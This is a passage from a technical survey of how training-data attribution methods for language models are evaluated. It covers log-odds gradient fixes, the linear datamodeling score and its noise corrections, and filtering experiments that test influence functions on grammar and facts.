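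BM25 does well because each function's name appears in all of that function's documents and in no others, which makes the test easy for a method that matches words. But the model could have learned the value of f7 only from those documents, so a method meant to find where the model learned it should find them too.

### Confident tokens and long documents

Yu and colleagues looked for the fault by scoring each token separately. Most gradient methods use the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The derivatives of the two quantities inside these losses are

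$$\frac{d}{dp}\log p=\frac{1}{p},\qquad \frac{d}{dp}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The first is $(1-p)$ times the second. By the chain rule, the same holds for the gradients with respect to the model's parameters:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. A token predicted with $p=0.5$ keeps half its weight, and one predicted with $p=0.99$ keeps only 1%. After fine-tuning, the model is nearly certain of the "v7" in "f7 returns v7", so the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the document's score. These weights give the exact size of the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues suspected on FTRACE.

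Only the tokens the model cannot predict keep their weight. In one Rule Routings document, item names scored highest under cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 for a query to which it was relevant. With log-odds gradients, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

Averaging over the document hides the remaining signal. A CATT document has about 240 tokens. If ten of them score 0.5 and the rest scatter around zero, those ten add only 0.02 to the average, and chance differences among the other 230 can easily outweigh that.

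Averaging token scores also favours short documents, which explains a good part of the damage from distractors. A distractor has about 12 tokens, so a token with a given score counts 20 times as much there as in a 240-token document. With log-odds gradients, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised the gradient product's recall on the distractor dataset from 0.05 to 0.85. TRAK also multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. That factor was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, whose random numbers and names the model could not predict, and below 0.01 for the documents it had memorised, so TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query. Distractors as long as the real documents would be a cleaner test of wording.

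Still, wording probably plays a part. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of letters, or structured data, and compared the gradients of the answers across eight language models. After correction for noise, the cosine similarity was near 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same type of format and near zero for the same benchmark in different types. Letter answers were also 3.7 times as common among the examples LESS chose for a multiple-choice test as in the full pool. A CATT distractor has exactly the same format as the query, so a gradient method could also favour it for its format.

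That may not be entirely a mistake. A distractor trains the model to finish "The output of" with v7, which is also the completion the query is meant to produce. Distractors are marked wrong in the answer key because they do not state the fact, but some may still influence the answer. Models trained with distractors answered somewhat fewer questions correctly, so there is no sign that distractors help in general. Testing whether they affect a particular answer would require removing one function's distractors and retraining.

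### The repair

Yu and colleagues change the method by computing the training documents' gradients from the log-odds and scoring each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. For the gradient product with 50 documents per fact and distractors, recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.35 with log-odds alone, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, and 1.00 with both.

The next table gives recall before and after the repair, averaged over the number of documents per fact.

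| Method | Function Bindings | With distractors | Rule Routings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.07 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.99 | 0.04 to 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.06 to 1.00 | 0.19 to 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 to 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.32 |
| TRAK | 0.36 to 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.03 |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Among the six methods that allow both changes, the average gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient product. TRAK is not included because its compression mixes all of a document's tokens together, so it can use the log-odds but not the top ten tokens.

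These gains come from a benchmark that suits the repair. In Function Bindings, a single repeated token gives the answer, so the evidence in a document is short by design. On Rule Routings, where the evidence is spread over more words, the repaired methods were still far behind BM25. The models are also unusually overtrained. One model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge, fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after it learned the functions, and to 19.7% with distractors. The factor $(1-p)$ does the most harm when a model has memorised its training documents, so it should do less harm when a model sees each document only once. The number of tokens, ten here, would also be hard to choose on real training data, which has no known right answers to tune it against.

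### A check by retraining

The test on FTRACE-TREX resolves some of these doubts, since it uses real sentences and measures influence directly. Yu and colleagues picked 50 facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning, and each method ranked the whole training set for each fact. The researchers removed 11,522 of the highest-ranked examples, as many as the answer key lists for those facts, and repeated the fine-tuning with eight random seeds. Models retrained without any removal answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly.

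| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy, original method (points) | Drop with log-odds (points) | Share of the answer key removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by TRAK | 8 | 40 | 13%, then 24% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 17%, then 27% |
| Chosen by gradient product | 7 | 22 | 8%, then 17% |
| Chosen by BM25 | 15 | – | 76% |
| The answer key itself | 9 | – | 100% |

The change of loss helped every method. Averaging only the top ten tokens moved the result by only six points at most, so this part of the fix may be useful mainly on documents like CATT's.

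Some of TRAK's improvement from 8 to 40 probably restores what it could already do with more models. The original *TRAK* experiment produced a drop of 34% by combining ten models trained on random subsets of the data, while Yu and colleagues used one model. The protocols differ in other ways too. The gain for EK-FAC, from 30 to 44, may be a better guide to what the new loss adds to a method that already works.

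Removing TRAK's improved choices also lowered accuracy by 12 points on other questions about the same relations, such as birthplace or nationality, and by at most 4 points on unrelated questions. Some of the removed examples must therefore have taught the model a general pattern of answering, which is consistent with how few of them were in the answer key.

### When a strong baseline is informative

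Surface similarity inflates a baseline's score when the correct documents share distinctive words with the query and the wrong ones do not. In the extreme case, Function Bindings, BM25 has perfect recall, but this shows only that the documents are easy to find. BM25 would score the same if the model had never trained on them. On FTRACE-TREX, BM25 found three quarters of the answer key, yet removing what it chose did about a third as much damage as removing what the improved EK-FAC chose.

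Rewording can deflate the same score. In FakeWiki, replacing words in the question cut SBERT's recall for Qwen2.5-7B from 70.9 to 18.3. When SBERT searched with only the model's answer, its recall was 59.2. Most of the loss therefore came from including the garbled question in the search, which an investigator could leave out. Beating a baseline handicapped in this way is weak evidence that a method has found real influence.

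Anti-documents are a fairer obstacle, because a person checking a source does need to tell an article that contains the answer from one that only covers the topic. But FakeWiki pairs every article with a near-copy that lacks the answer. Ordinary training data probably has fewer of these, so a baseline's score on FakeWiki may underestimate how useful it is elsewhere.

A strong baseline can also expose a real fault in the other methods, as it did in CATT. That inference depends on the facts being invented. On FTRACE, a gradient method could score below BM25 because it found influential sentences that were missing from the answer key. In Function Bindings without distractors, the model had no source outside the answer key for the value of f7, so low recall was hard to blame on the key. The gradient product went from 0.07 to 1.00 on the same trained models once the scoring changed, so the gradients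 already contained the information needed.

CATT does not yet have a version in which BM25 fails but the source of each fact is still certain. Yu and colleagues name this as a limitation and call for datasets where matching shared words does not reliably find the right documents. One way to build such a dataset would be to give each function a second name, teach the model separately that the two names are equivalent, and use only the second name in the queries. BM25 could then find the documents that link the names but not those that give the value. A method that traces what the model learned would have to find both.

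## Retraining on random subsets: the linear datamodeling score

We know where CATT's models learned a fact only because the fact was invented. For ordinary training data, the most direct test of an influence score is to change the data, retrain the model and check whether its behavior changes as the score predicts. Nobody has to judge whether a passage counts as support, and a method gets no credit for finding a document that resembles the query unless that document also changes the model. *TRAK* argues against inspecting a method's top results by eye for these reasons, and argues that an attribution method is useful only if it can predict how the model would behave after training on other data.

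The retrained models can also be reused to score any number of attribution methods on any number of queries. Unlike a pool, they don't put methods developed later at a disadvantage.

### Why removing one example at a time fails

In the simplest retraining test, called leave-one-out, we remove one training example, retrain the model and record the change in its loss on a query. Koh and Liang's formula estimates this change. The test needs a separate run for every example, and its results are noisy because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Removing one example often changes the model less than this randomness does.

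In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the problem on training sets small enough to test every example. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, removed each image in turn, and tested whether the effect on each test image differed from zero. When the starting parameters varied between runs, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, so a typical effect could easily have been chance. When only the order of the examples varied, the averages were 0.03 for the digits and 0.49 for the photographs. These figures probably understate the noise, because the test treats 2,500 pairings of the same 100 saved models as independent.

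Averaging over many runs would reveal small effects, but the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the desired standard error, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes. Suppose an example's effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. Estimating that effect with a standard error half its size takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without. Leaving out each example in turn from a training set of 50,000 such examples would require about 40 million runs.

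A low correlation with leave-one-out results is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken, and that even accurate scores would match its results poorly without many runs.

### The score step by step

Leaving out half of the data at once produces much larger effects. *TRAK* introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on this principle. For one query, the steps are:

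1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, usually half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times, and record its average output on the query, such as the log-odds of the right answer.
3. Add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in each subset $S$. The sum $g(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i$ is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual output, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

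$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$. The LDS of the method is the average of $\rho$ over many queries.

We can reuse four documents from the Warsaw example. B and C both state Curie's birthplace, D says that most Polish scientists came from Warsaw, and E is about soup. A method gives them scores of 3, 4, 1 and 0. The outputs below are invented.

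| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of "Warsaw" after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 7 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| C, D | 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B, E | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| D, E | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho=1-12/60=0.8$.

A real evaluation needs more subsets. *TRAK* puts the number of models at 100 to 500. In its tests, methods based on the similarity of internal representations could not usefully predict the outcome of retraining, although they do well when the answer key lists supporting documents. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because the LDS adds up scores over half the training set. A similarity method may rank the top documents well, but it isn't designed to make the sum of a thousand weak similarities meaningful.

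### How noise lowers the score

The randomness that ruins leave-one-out retraining also affects the LDS, and Vary and colleagues worked out by how much. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance in a query's output that comes from the choice of subset, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance between runs on the same subset, and $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ their ratio. Averaging $R$ runs per subset reduces the noise variance to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The noise is unrelated to the method's predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the output unchanged. But a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the noise makes one of those larger. The result is

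$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Strictly, this holds for the correlation of values instead of ranks, but in their tests the two differed by only about 0.02.

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from about 28,000 retrained models on three tasks: classifying photographs (CIFAR-10), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and predicting Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). Putting their median $\lambda$ for each task into the formula gives the percentages.

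| Task and model | $\lambda$ | Share of true score left, 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10, the variance between runs on the same images is more than three times the variance from changing half the images. One likely reason is that ResNet-9 starts from random parameters, while every run of BERT or GPT-2 starts from the same pretrained model.

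Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable. With five runs per subset, a method with a true score of 0.50 on both CIFAR-10 and QNLI would have a measured score of 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI. Scores from two papers on the same dataset can differ just as much if one paper uses a single run per subset and the other uses five.

On any one query, the noise shrinks every method's expected score by the same factor, which narrows the gaps between methods but doesn't change their order. Averaging over queries can change the order, because $\lambda$ differs between queries. Suppose the first query has no noise, and noise halves every score on the second. Method A has true scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and method B has 0.5 and 0.4. A has the higher true average (0.50 to 0.45), but B has the higher measured average (0.35 to 0.30).

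### Correcting the score

Running each subset more often reduces the noise, but with a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which takes only two runs per subset, and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the variance of the averaged outputs to estimate $\sigma_F^2$. If $\lambda$ is 3.43 and a method scores 0.30 with two runs per subset, the corrected score is $0.30\times\sqrt{1+3.43/2}$, or 0.49. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two runs left much less bias than averaging 20 runs without it.

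To compare a new method with published results, researchers can also use the estimated noise to calculate what the usual five-run score would have been. On the three tasks, this reached the same accuracy as retraining on every subset five times, with half to a fifth as many retrainings.

A separate bias comes from using few subsets. The expected value of Spearman's correlation in a sample differs from the true value by $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau. Tau is usually closer to zero than $\rho$, so small samples give scores that are too low. The unbiased estimate is

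$$\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

With this formula, 32 subsets scored TRAK on CIFAR-10 as accurately as 96 did without it. That result is an average over 2,000 queries, with 40 runs per subset. The correction can mislead for a single query. In the Warsaw example, $\hat\rho$ is 0.8 and $\hat\tau$ is 0.67, so the formula gives a perfect 1.0 even though two subsets are in the wrong order.

The attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model the method analyses. This noise lowers the LDS in the same way, but by a different amount for each method, so it can change how the methods rank. Averaging the scores from several models reduces the noise. Vary and colleagues could predict the LDS of a large ensemble from two members in most cases, usually to within 0.008, although single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five. If one method is given ten models and another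 is given one, the difference in their LDS may come from the size of the ensemble.

A method's LDS also depends on how it is tuned. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that raising one setting of an influence function method from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its LDS. The best settings differed between datasets and models. Someone with a set of retrained models can try many settings without further training, but someone tracing the outputs of a new model has no such set and must guess.

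### When effects do not add up

The LDS adds scores to make predictions, which assumes that each document contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. The Warsaw example violates this assumption. The model did better with C and D than with B and C, so D would need a higher score than B. But it also did better with B and E than with D and E, which would require the opposite. No fixed scores can satisfy both conditions, so an additive method that gives B and D different scores can get at most 0.8 on these subsets. Equal scores would produce ties and raise the limit only to 0.89.

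B is worth little when C is present because the two are redundant. If $z$ is 1 when a document is in the subset and 0 otherwise, the model can give the birthplace when $z_B+z_C-z_Bz_C$ is 1. Documents can also be complementary. If a question requires four facts, each in a different document, the model can answer it only when $z_1z_2z_3z_4=1$. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, tested how much such products matter by fitting formulas directly to the results of retraining. In one task, a small model had to chain three relations, and 24 groups of training data supplied those relations, some redundantly. A formula that allowed interactions between groups had 89% less squared error on unseen subsets than the best additive one. The gap was smaller when the researchers fine-tuned a model on factual associations, where the additive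 formula explained 58% of the variance and the one with interactions explained 67%.

Additive scores can therefore capture much of what happens in fine-tuning, but a method may still lose credit for missing an interaction that no list of scores can express. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) rejects the LDS for this reason when tracing visual concepts such as eyeglasses. In one collection of portraits, many such attributes appear in over half of the images. Removing half the data therefore leaves plenty of examples, and a model's ability to draw the concept changes sharply only once enough of them are missing. The paper instead checks whether the top-ranked images contain the concept. This avoids the problem but goes back to an answer key that does not measure influence.

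### Rare causes and small models

Random subsets seldom remove all the sources of a redundant fact. If ten documents state it, a random half of a large training set lacks all ten only about once in 1,000 draws, so an evaluation with a few hundred subsets probably won't show what the model does without them. For an average query in FTRACE-TREX, with 83 supporting examples, the chance is about 1 in $10^{25}$. If each subset keeps only a tenth of the data, about a third of the subsets would lack all ten documents, but a model trained on so little may behave differently in other ways.

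The LDS also gives little weight to the top of the list, the part people read. Suppose the most influential document accounts for 1% of the variance between subsets. A method that gives it a score of zero and predicts everything else perfectly still has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.99}$, or 0.995. Precision@k would detect the mistake, but there is no reliable answer key to calculate it from.

At the other extreme, subsets that leave out very little data have the same problem as leave-one-out retraining. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that LDS values drop sharply when each subset omits a single example.

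The most serious limit is the amount of computation required. A hundred subsets with five runs each means training 500 models, which is practical for a small image classifier or for fine-tuning GPT-2, but not for pretraining a model like the 8-billion-parameter one that Chang and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues calculated the LDS for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, but used the tail-patch score instead for models with 7 billion and 70 billion. Most language-model results also cover only the fine-tuning data, because every run starts from the same pretrained model.

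### Holding the training run fixed

The noise disappears if every retraining uses the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. The question then becomes how one particular model would have turned out with different data, instead of what training produces on average. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that an attribution method can answer this question almost perfectly. Their method gives each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and calculates the derivative of the finished model's output $f$ with respect to every weight by working backwards through the whole training run. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples $A$ is then

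$$\Delta f\approx-\sum_{i\in A}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

Influence functions approximate the same derivative from the finished model alone.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap is probably because MAGIC is designed to predict a single training run, while the earlier methods estimate an average over runs and cannot predict the quirks of one.

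MAGIC still predicts by summing fixed scores, so its success means that effects add up when the change to the data is small, and that other methods score low in this setting because their estimates are poor. MAGIC became less accurate as the share of data removed grew to 20%, and the usual LDS removes half.

To reach this accuracy, the method needs 3 to 5 times as much compute for each query as training the model does, whereas the compute for TRAK or EK-FAC barely rises with the number of queries. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the weights must not change the derivative wildly. Many standard procedures fail this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method cannot measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

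Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by running the backward calculation on weighted combinations of queries, then estimating each query's scores from fewer passes. They tested this on ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters. They found that the combinations that give the highest LDS are not the ones that recover the scores most accurately. The LDS is a rank correlation, so it ignores the size of the predictions. A method whose predictions are all a hundred times too large gets the same LDS as it would if they were the right size, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how much a removal would matter.

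A fixed run also makes leave-one-out retraining usable again. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed one example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and compared the change in loss with an estimate that follows the path of training. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.09 at 0.001. The estimate treats each step as linear, and the errors from doing so grow and accumulate when the steps are larger. Noise between runs cannot explain the low correlation, which therefore points to a fault in the estimate.

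### Attributing a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead keep the randomness. In their view, a training set determines a distribution of possible models, and each run draws one of them. The influence of an example is the difference between the distributions with and without it. This difference can be measured by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution would have to move to become the other.

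The LDS tests only how well a method predicts the model's average output across training runs. Suppose every run gives "Warsaw" a probability of 50% when a certain document is in the training set. Without it, half of the runs give 10% and the other half 90%. The average stays at 50%, so an LDS with many runs per subset would count the document as having no effect, even though removing it makes the output vary widely between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

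They propose a distributional LDS, which would rank subsets by their effect on the variance or the whole distribution, and their first results show that it ranks data points differently. It would also need more compute, since estimating a spread takes more runs per subset than estimating an average. Their demonstrations so far use small regression problems and handwritten digits.

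## Removing a known property from the training text: a test of influence functions

A random half of a training set almost always contains at least one source of a redundant fact. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that removes the sources deliberately. They chose a property in advance, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence in which they detected it. If a model trained on the remaining text fails a query that a model trained on the full text answers correctly, the removed sentences probably enabled the correct answer. Researchers can then check whether influence functions identify those sentences.

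Such an answer key is sound only if the filter recognises the property and the model learns that property from the sentences that show it, rather than by combining hints from other text.

### Training with and without the property

The researchers first split the training text into sentences with the property and sentences without it. They then train two models from the same starting parameters, a full model on all the text and a filtered model on only the sentences without the property. Each query pairs a right sentence with one or more wrong ones, and a model passes if it gives the right sentence the highest probability. The researchers keep only the queries that the full model passes and the filtered model fails. For each of these, an influence function ranks the training sentences, and Precision@10 is the share of the top ten that have the property.

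Influence on the right sentence alone could reflect many things. A training sentence about an injured boy may make "The boy hurt himself" more likely whether or not it contains a word like "himself". The main ranking therefore uses the influence contrast,

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-),$$

where $z$ is a training sentence, $s^+$ the right sentence and $s^-$ a wrong one, here "The boy hurt herself". Suppose that the sentence about an injured boy has an influence of 0.30 on the right version and 0.29 on the wrong one, while a sentence about a politician who praised himself has 0.12 and 0.02. The first has the larger influence on the right sentence, but the second has the larger contrast (0.10 against 0.01) and ranks higher.

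Someone investigating an ordinary output may not have a matching wrong sentence, or may not know which of the two is right. Ranking by the right sentence alone gave similar results for facts and two of the four grammatical patterns, but much worse results for the other two, reflexives and polarity items.

### Four grammatical patterns and two sets of facts

The grammatical tests used GPT-2-style models with 125 or 356 million parameters, trained from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text from the Common Corpus collection. Reflexives are words such as "himself", which must agree with the subject. Polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation or a question.

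For facts, the researchers used BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 links between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. Each fact is phrased in three ways, and the model picks from up to 60 candidate answers each time. It counts as having learned the fact only if it is right all three times. Common Corpus contained little support for these facts, so the researchers trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences of the training text. For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed the sentences naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one entity if it had fewer than 30,000 mentions, since deleting every mention of a frequently mentioned entity such as France would have changed the text too much.

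The table gives the results of the largest models. On the grammatical pairs, guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Right and wrong sentence | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, property removed | Queries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
| Polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |
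| Question words | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 |

### What the influence functions found

Of the three influence functions, GradSim uses only the cosine similarity between gradients, while TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler form of EK-FAC) approximate the Hessian in different ways. The next table gives Precision@10 under the contrast for the largest model.

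| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question words | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

TrackStar did best on facts, but precision was at most 35% for Common Corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. These figures are probably too high because, to save computation, the researchers ranked all of a fact's sentences against a sample of five million others, about one in 39 of the other sentences in the Wikipedia text. The full text contains many more wrong sentences that could rank in the top ten.

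BM25 reached 100% on reflexives, but the design of the test guaranteed that result. The two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so after the subtraction only "himself" raises a training sentence's score. The filter had removed reflexives by matching the same words, so any sentence BM25 finds this way is in the answer key by definition.

The subtraction hurts BM25 on factual items. "Paris" occurs in both the right and the wrong sentence and cancels out, which leaves "France" against "Germany". A sentence that mentions only France therefore scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France, although only the second counts as correct. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the right sentence alone, so its poor result with the subtraction does not contradict its lead on FTRACE. The polarity items probably have the same problem, because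 the subtraction leaves only "not".

BM25 matched the best influence function on question words, but this result is harder to interpret. The two sentences in each pair contain the same words in a different order, and BM25 ignores order, so its contrast should be zero for every training sentence.

### Wrong results or missing answers

Most of the top results for facts were wrong according to the key. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some of the rest used the relation's wording with a different answer, such as "capital of" in a sentence about Germany.

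Part of the problem is the answer key, which counts a sentence as correct only if it names both entities. The filter also removed sentences naming just one of the less common entities, so a method loses credit for ranking one of those sentences first, even though the filtered model was not trained on it.

Two other retraining studies suggest that sentences naming one entity do contribute to learning a fact. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) restarted OLMo 2 models from early checkpoints and repeated a stretch of training in which the models had learned certain facts. When they replaced the documents that mention both entities in a fact, accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that score only when they replaced every document that mentions either entity. This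 replaced 17% to 44% of the documents, but accuracy on other facts barely changed.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained an English model further on Persian text. They tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each paired with four similar wrong answers.

| Removed from the Persian text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% |
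| Sentences naming both entities | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject | 32.4% |
| A similar amount of other text | 47.2% |

Removing the other sentences about the subject did slightly more damage than removing those that named both entities. The last row rules out the loss of text as the cause. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model links entities across neighbouring sentences.

Neither study shows that the sentences K-FAC ranked first had any effect. A mention of France may also make "France" a more likely answer to any question about countries. The mention would then influence the output without being evidence about Paris. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the Wikipedia set-up, fits a curve that puts a model's chance of answering correctly at 12% when the two entities never share a sentence. Christoph and colleagues attribute this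 to educated guesses, help from related facts and sentences that their matching missed.

The key is also too broad, because a sentence can name both entities without stating how they are related. According to *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), models easily learn that two names occur together, but this knowledge generalises poorly to reasoning. Knowing that two names occur together may be enough for BEAR, which only requires the model to prefer one name over others.

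Some of the errors do seem to come from the influence functions. For facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the division of each gradient by its length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

For grammar, most of the supposed errors contained part of the pattern. A top result for "The boy hurt himself" might be a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but has a pronoun that matches "boy". For polarity items, a top result might contain a negation but no polarity item. But these cues are common in English, and the study does not report how often they occur in randomly chosen sentences.

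The filtered model's score doesn't show whether sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" help a model learn reflexives. The filtered model was trained on plenty of them and still scored 49.9% on reflexives, so they were not enough on their own. But its training text never included "himself", so it could not apply anything it learned from those sentences about when to use that word. The same sentences could have improved the full model's score. Comparing the two models therefore shows that the removed sentences were needed, but not whether others were needed too.

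*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tests the effect of partial cues on 15 grammatical phenomena, including reflexives, by removing the cues and leaving the direct examples in place. Removing the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy by 3 to 44 percentage points more than removing matched random ones, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences met some of the structural conditions for the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. For every phenomenon, direct examples made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall, so at least 66% of that list would count as wrong under an answer key that contained only direct examples.

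This is good evidence that an answer key of influential sentences should include partial cues. But it concerns large groups of sentences, so the top ten for any one query could still be poor choices. The effect was largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned, where the removed sentences may have supported fragile habits more than grammar.

### How much the removal establishes

For facts, the second step of the test mostly failed. The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the supported facts, and the filtered model still answered 398 of them. On Common Corpus, the filtered model still answered 61 of 113. It may have learned these facts from single mentions of common entities, which had stayed in the text, or from names the filter missed. Models can also infer facts from other text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, retrained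 a model without a given Wikipedia article and found that it could still predict some facts that no other article appeared to state.

The facts that remain in the test should be the ones that depend most on the removed sentences, which ought to favour the influence functions. But some may have passed the check by chance. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once, with the sentences in a different order for each, so noise between training runs makes the models' answers differ on some facts. The filtered model fails on a fact if it gets just one of the three phrasings wrong.

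The opposite cases suggest how often this happened. On Wikipedia, the filtered model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong, although the researchers had not targeted the sentences behind any of them. They explain some of these by reduced competition, since a model that has never read about Warsaw is less likely to choose it over Prague as the Czech capital. If the rest are noise, we should expect about as many chance changes among the 261 facts in the test. In the worst case, the removal changed the model's answer for only about 100 of the 261.

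The smallest model has the same problem with reflexives. Two models guessing independently would leave about 250 of 1,000 pairs in the test, and the models trained on 68 million tokens left 276. Removing the reflexives even raised accuracy, from 58.1% to 61.7%. Yet the influence functions found reflexive sentences more precisely for the small training texts than for the largest one. For the largest model, K-FAC's precision on reflexives was only slightly higher for queries that passed the check than for the others. High precision here may therefore reflect similarity between sentences more than what the model learned from them.

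The results also depend on how sentences are scored. The tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens and leaves other reflexives whole, which puts "himself" at a disadvantage when a sentence's score is the product of its token probabilities. After a correction for length, K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46% on reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% on polarity items, though only eight polarity queries were left. The order of the three influence functions stayed the same.

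The filters for the other two patterns were imperfect. In a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences for each pattern, the filter for "there" quantifiers caught 78% of the true examples, and 93% of what it caught was correct. For question words, both figures were 62%, so about 38% of the true examples stayed in the base text, where they count as errors if a method returns them. A method that returned only true examples, chosen at random, would score about 62%, and K-FAC's 50% looks considerably better against that figure. The filtered model still scored 91% on "there" quantifiers, which may be due to the sentences the filter missed or to indirect learning. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on text filtered for a wide range of grammatical patterns still judged those patterns well.

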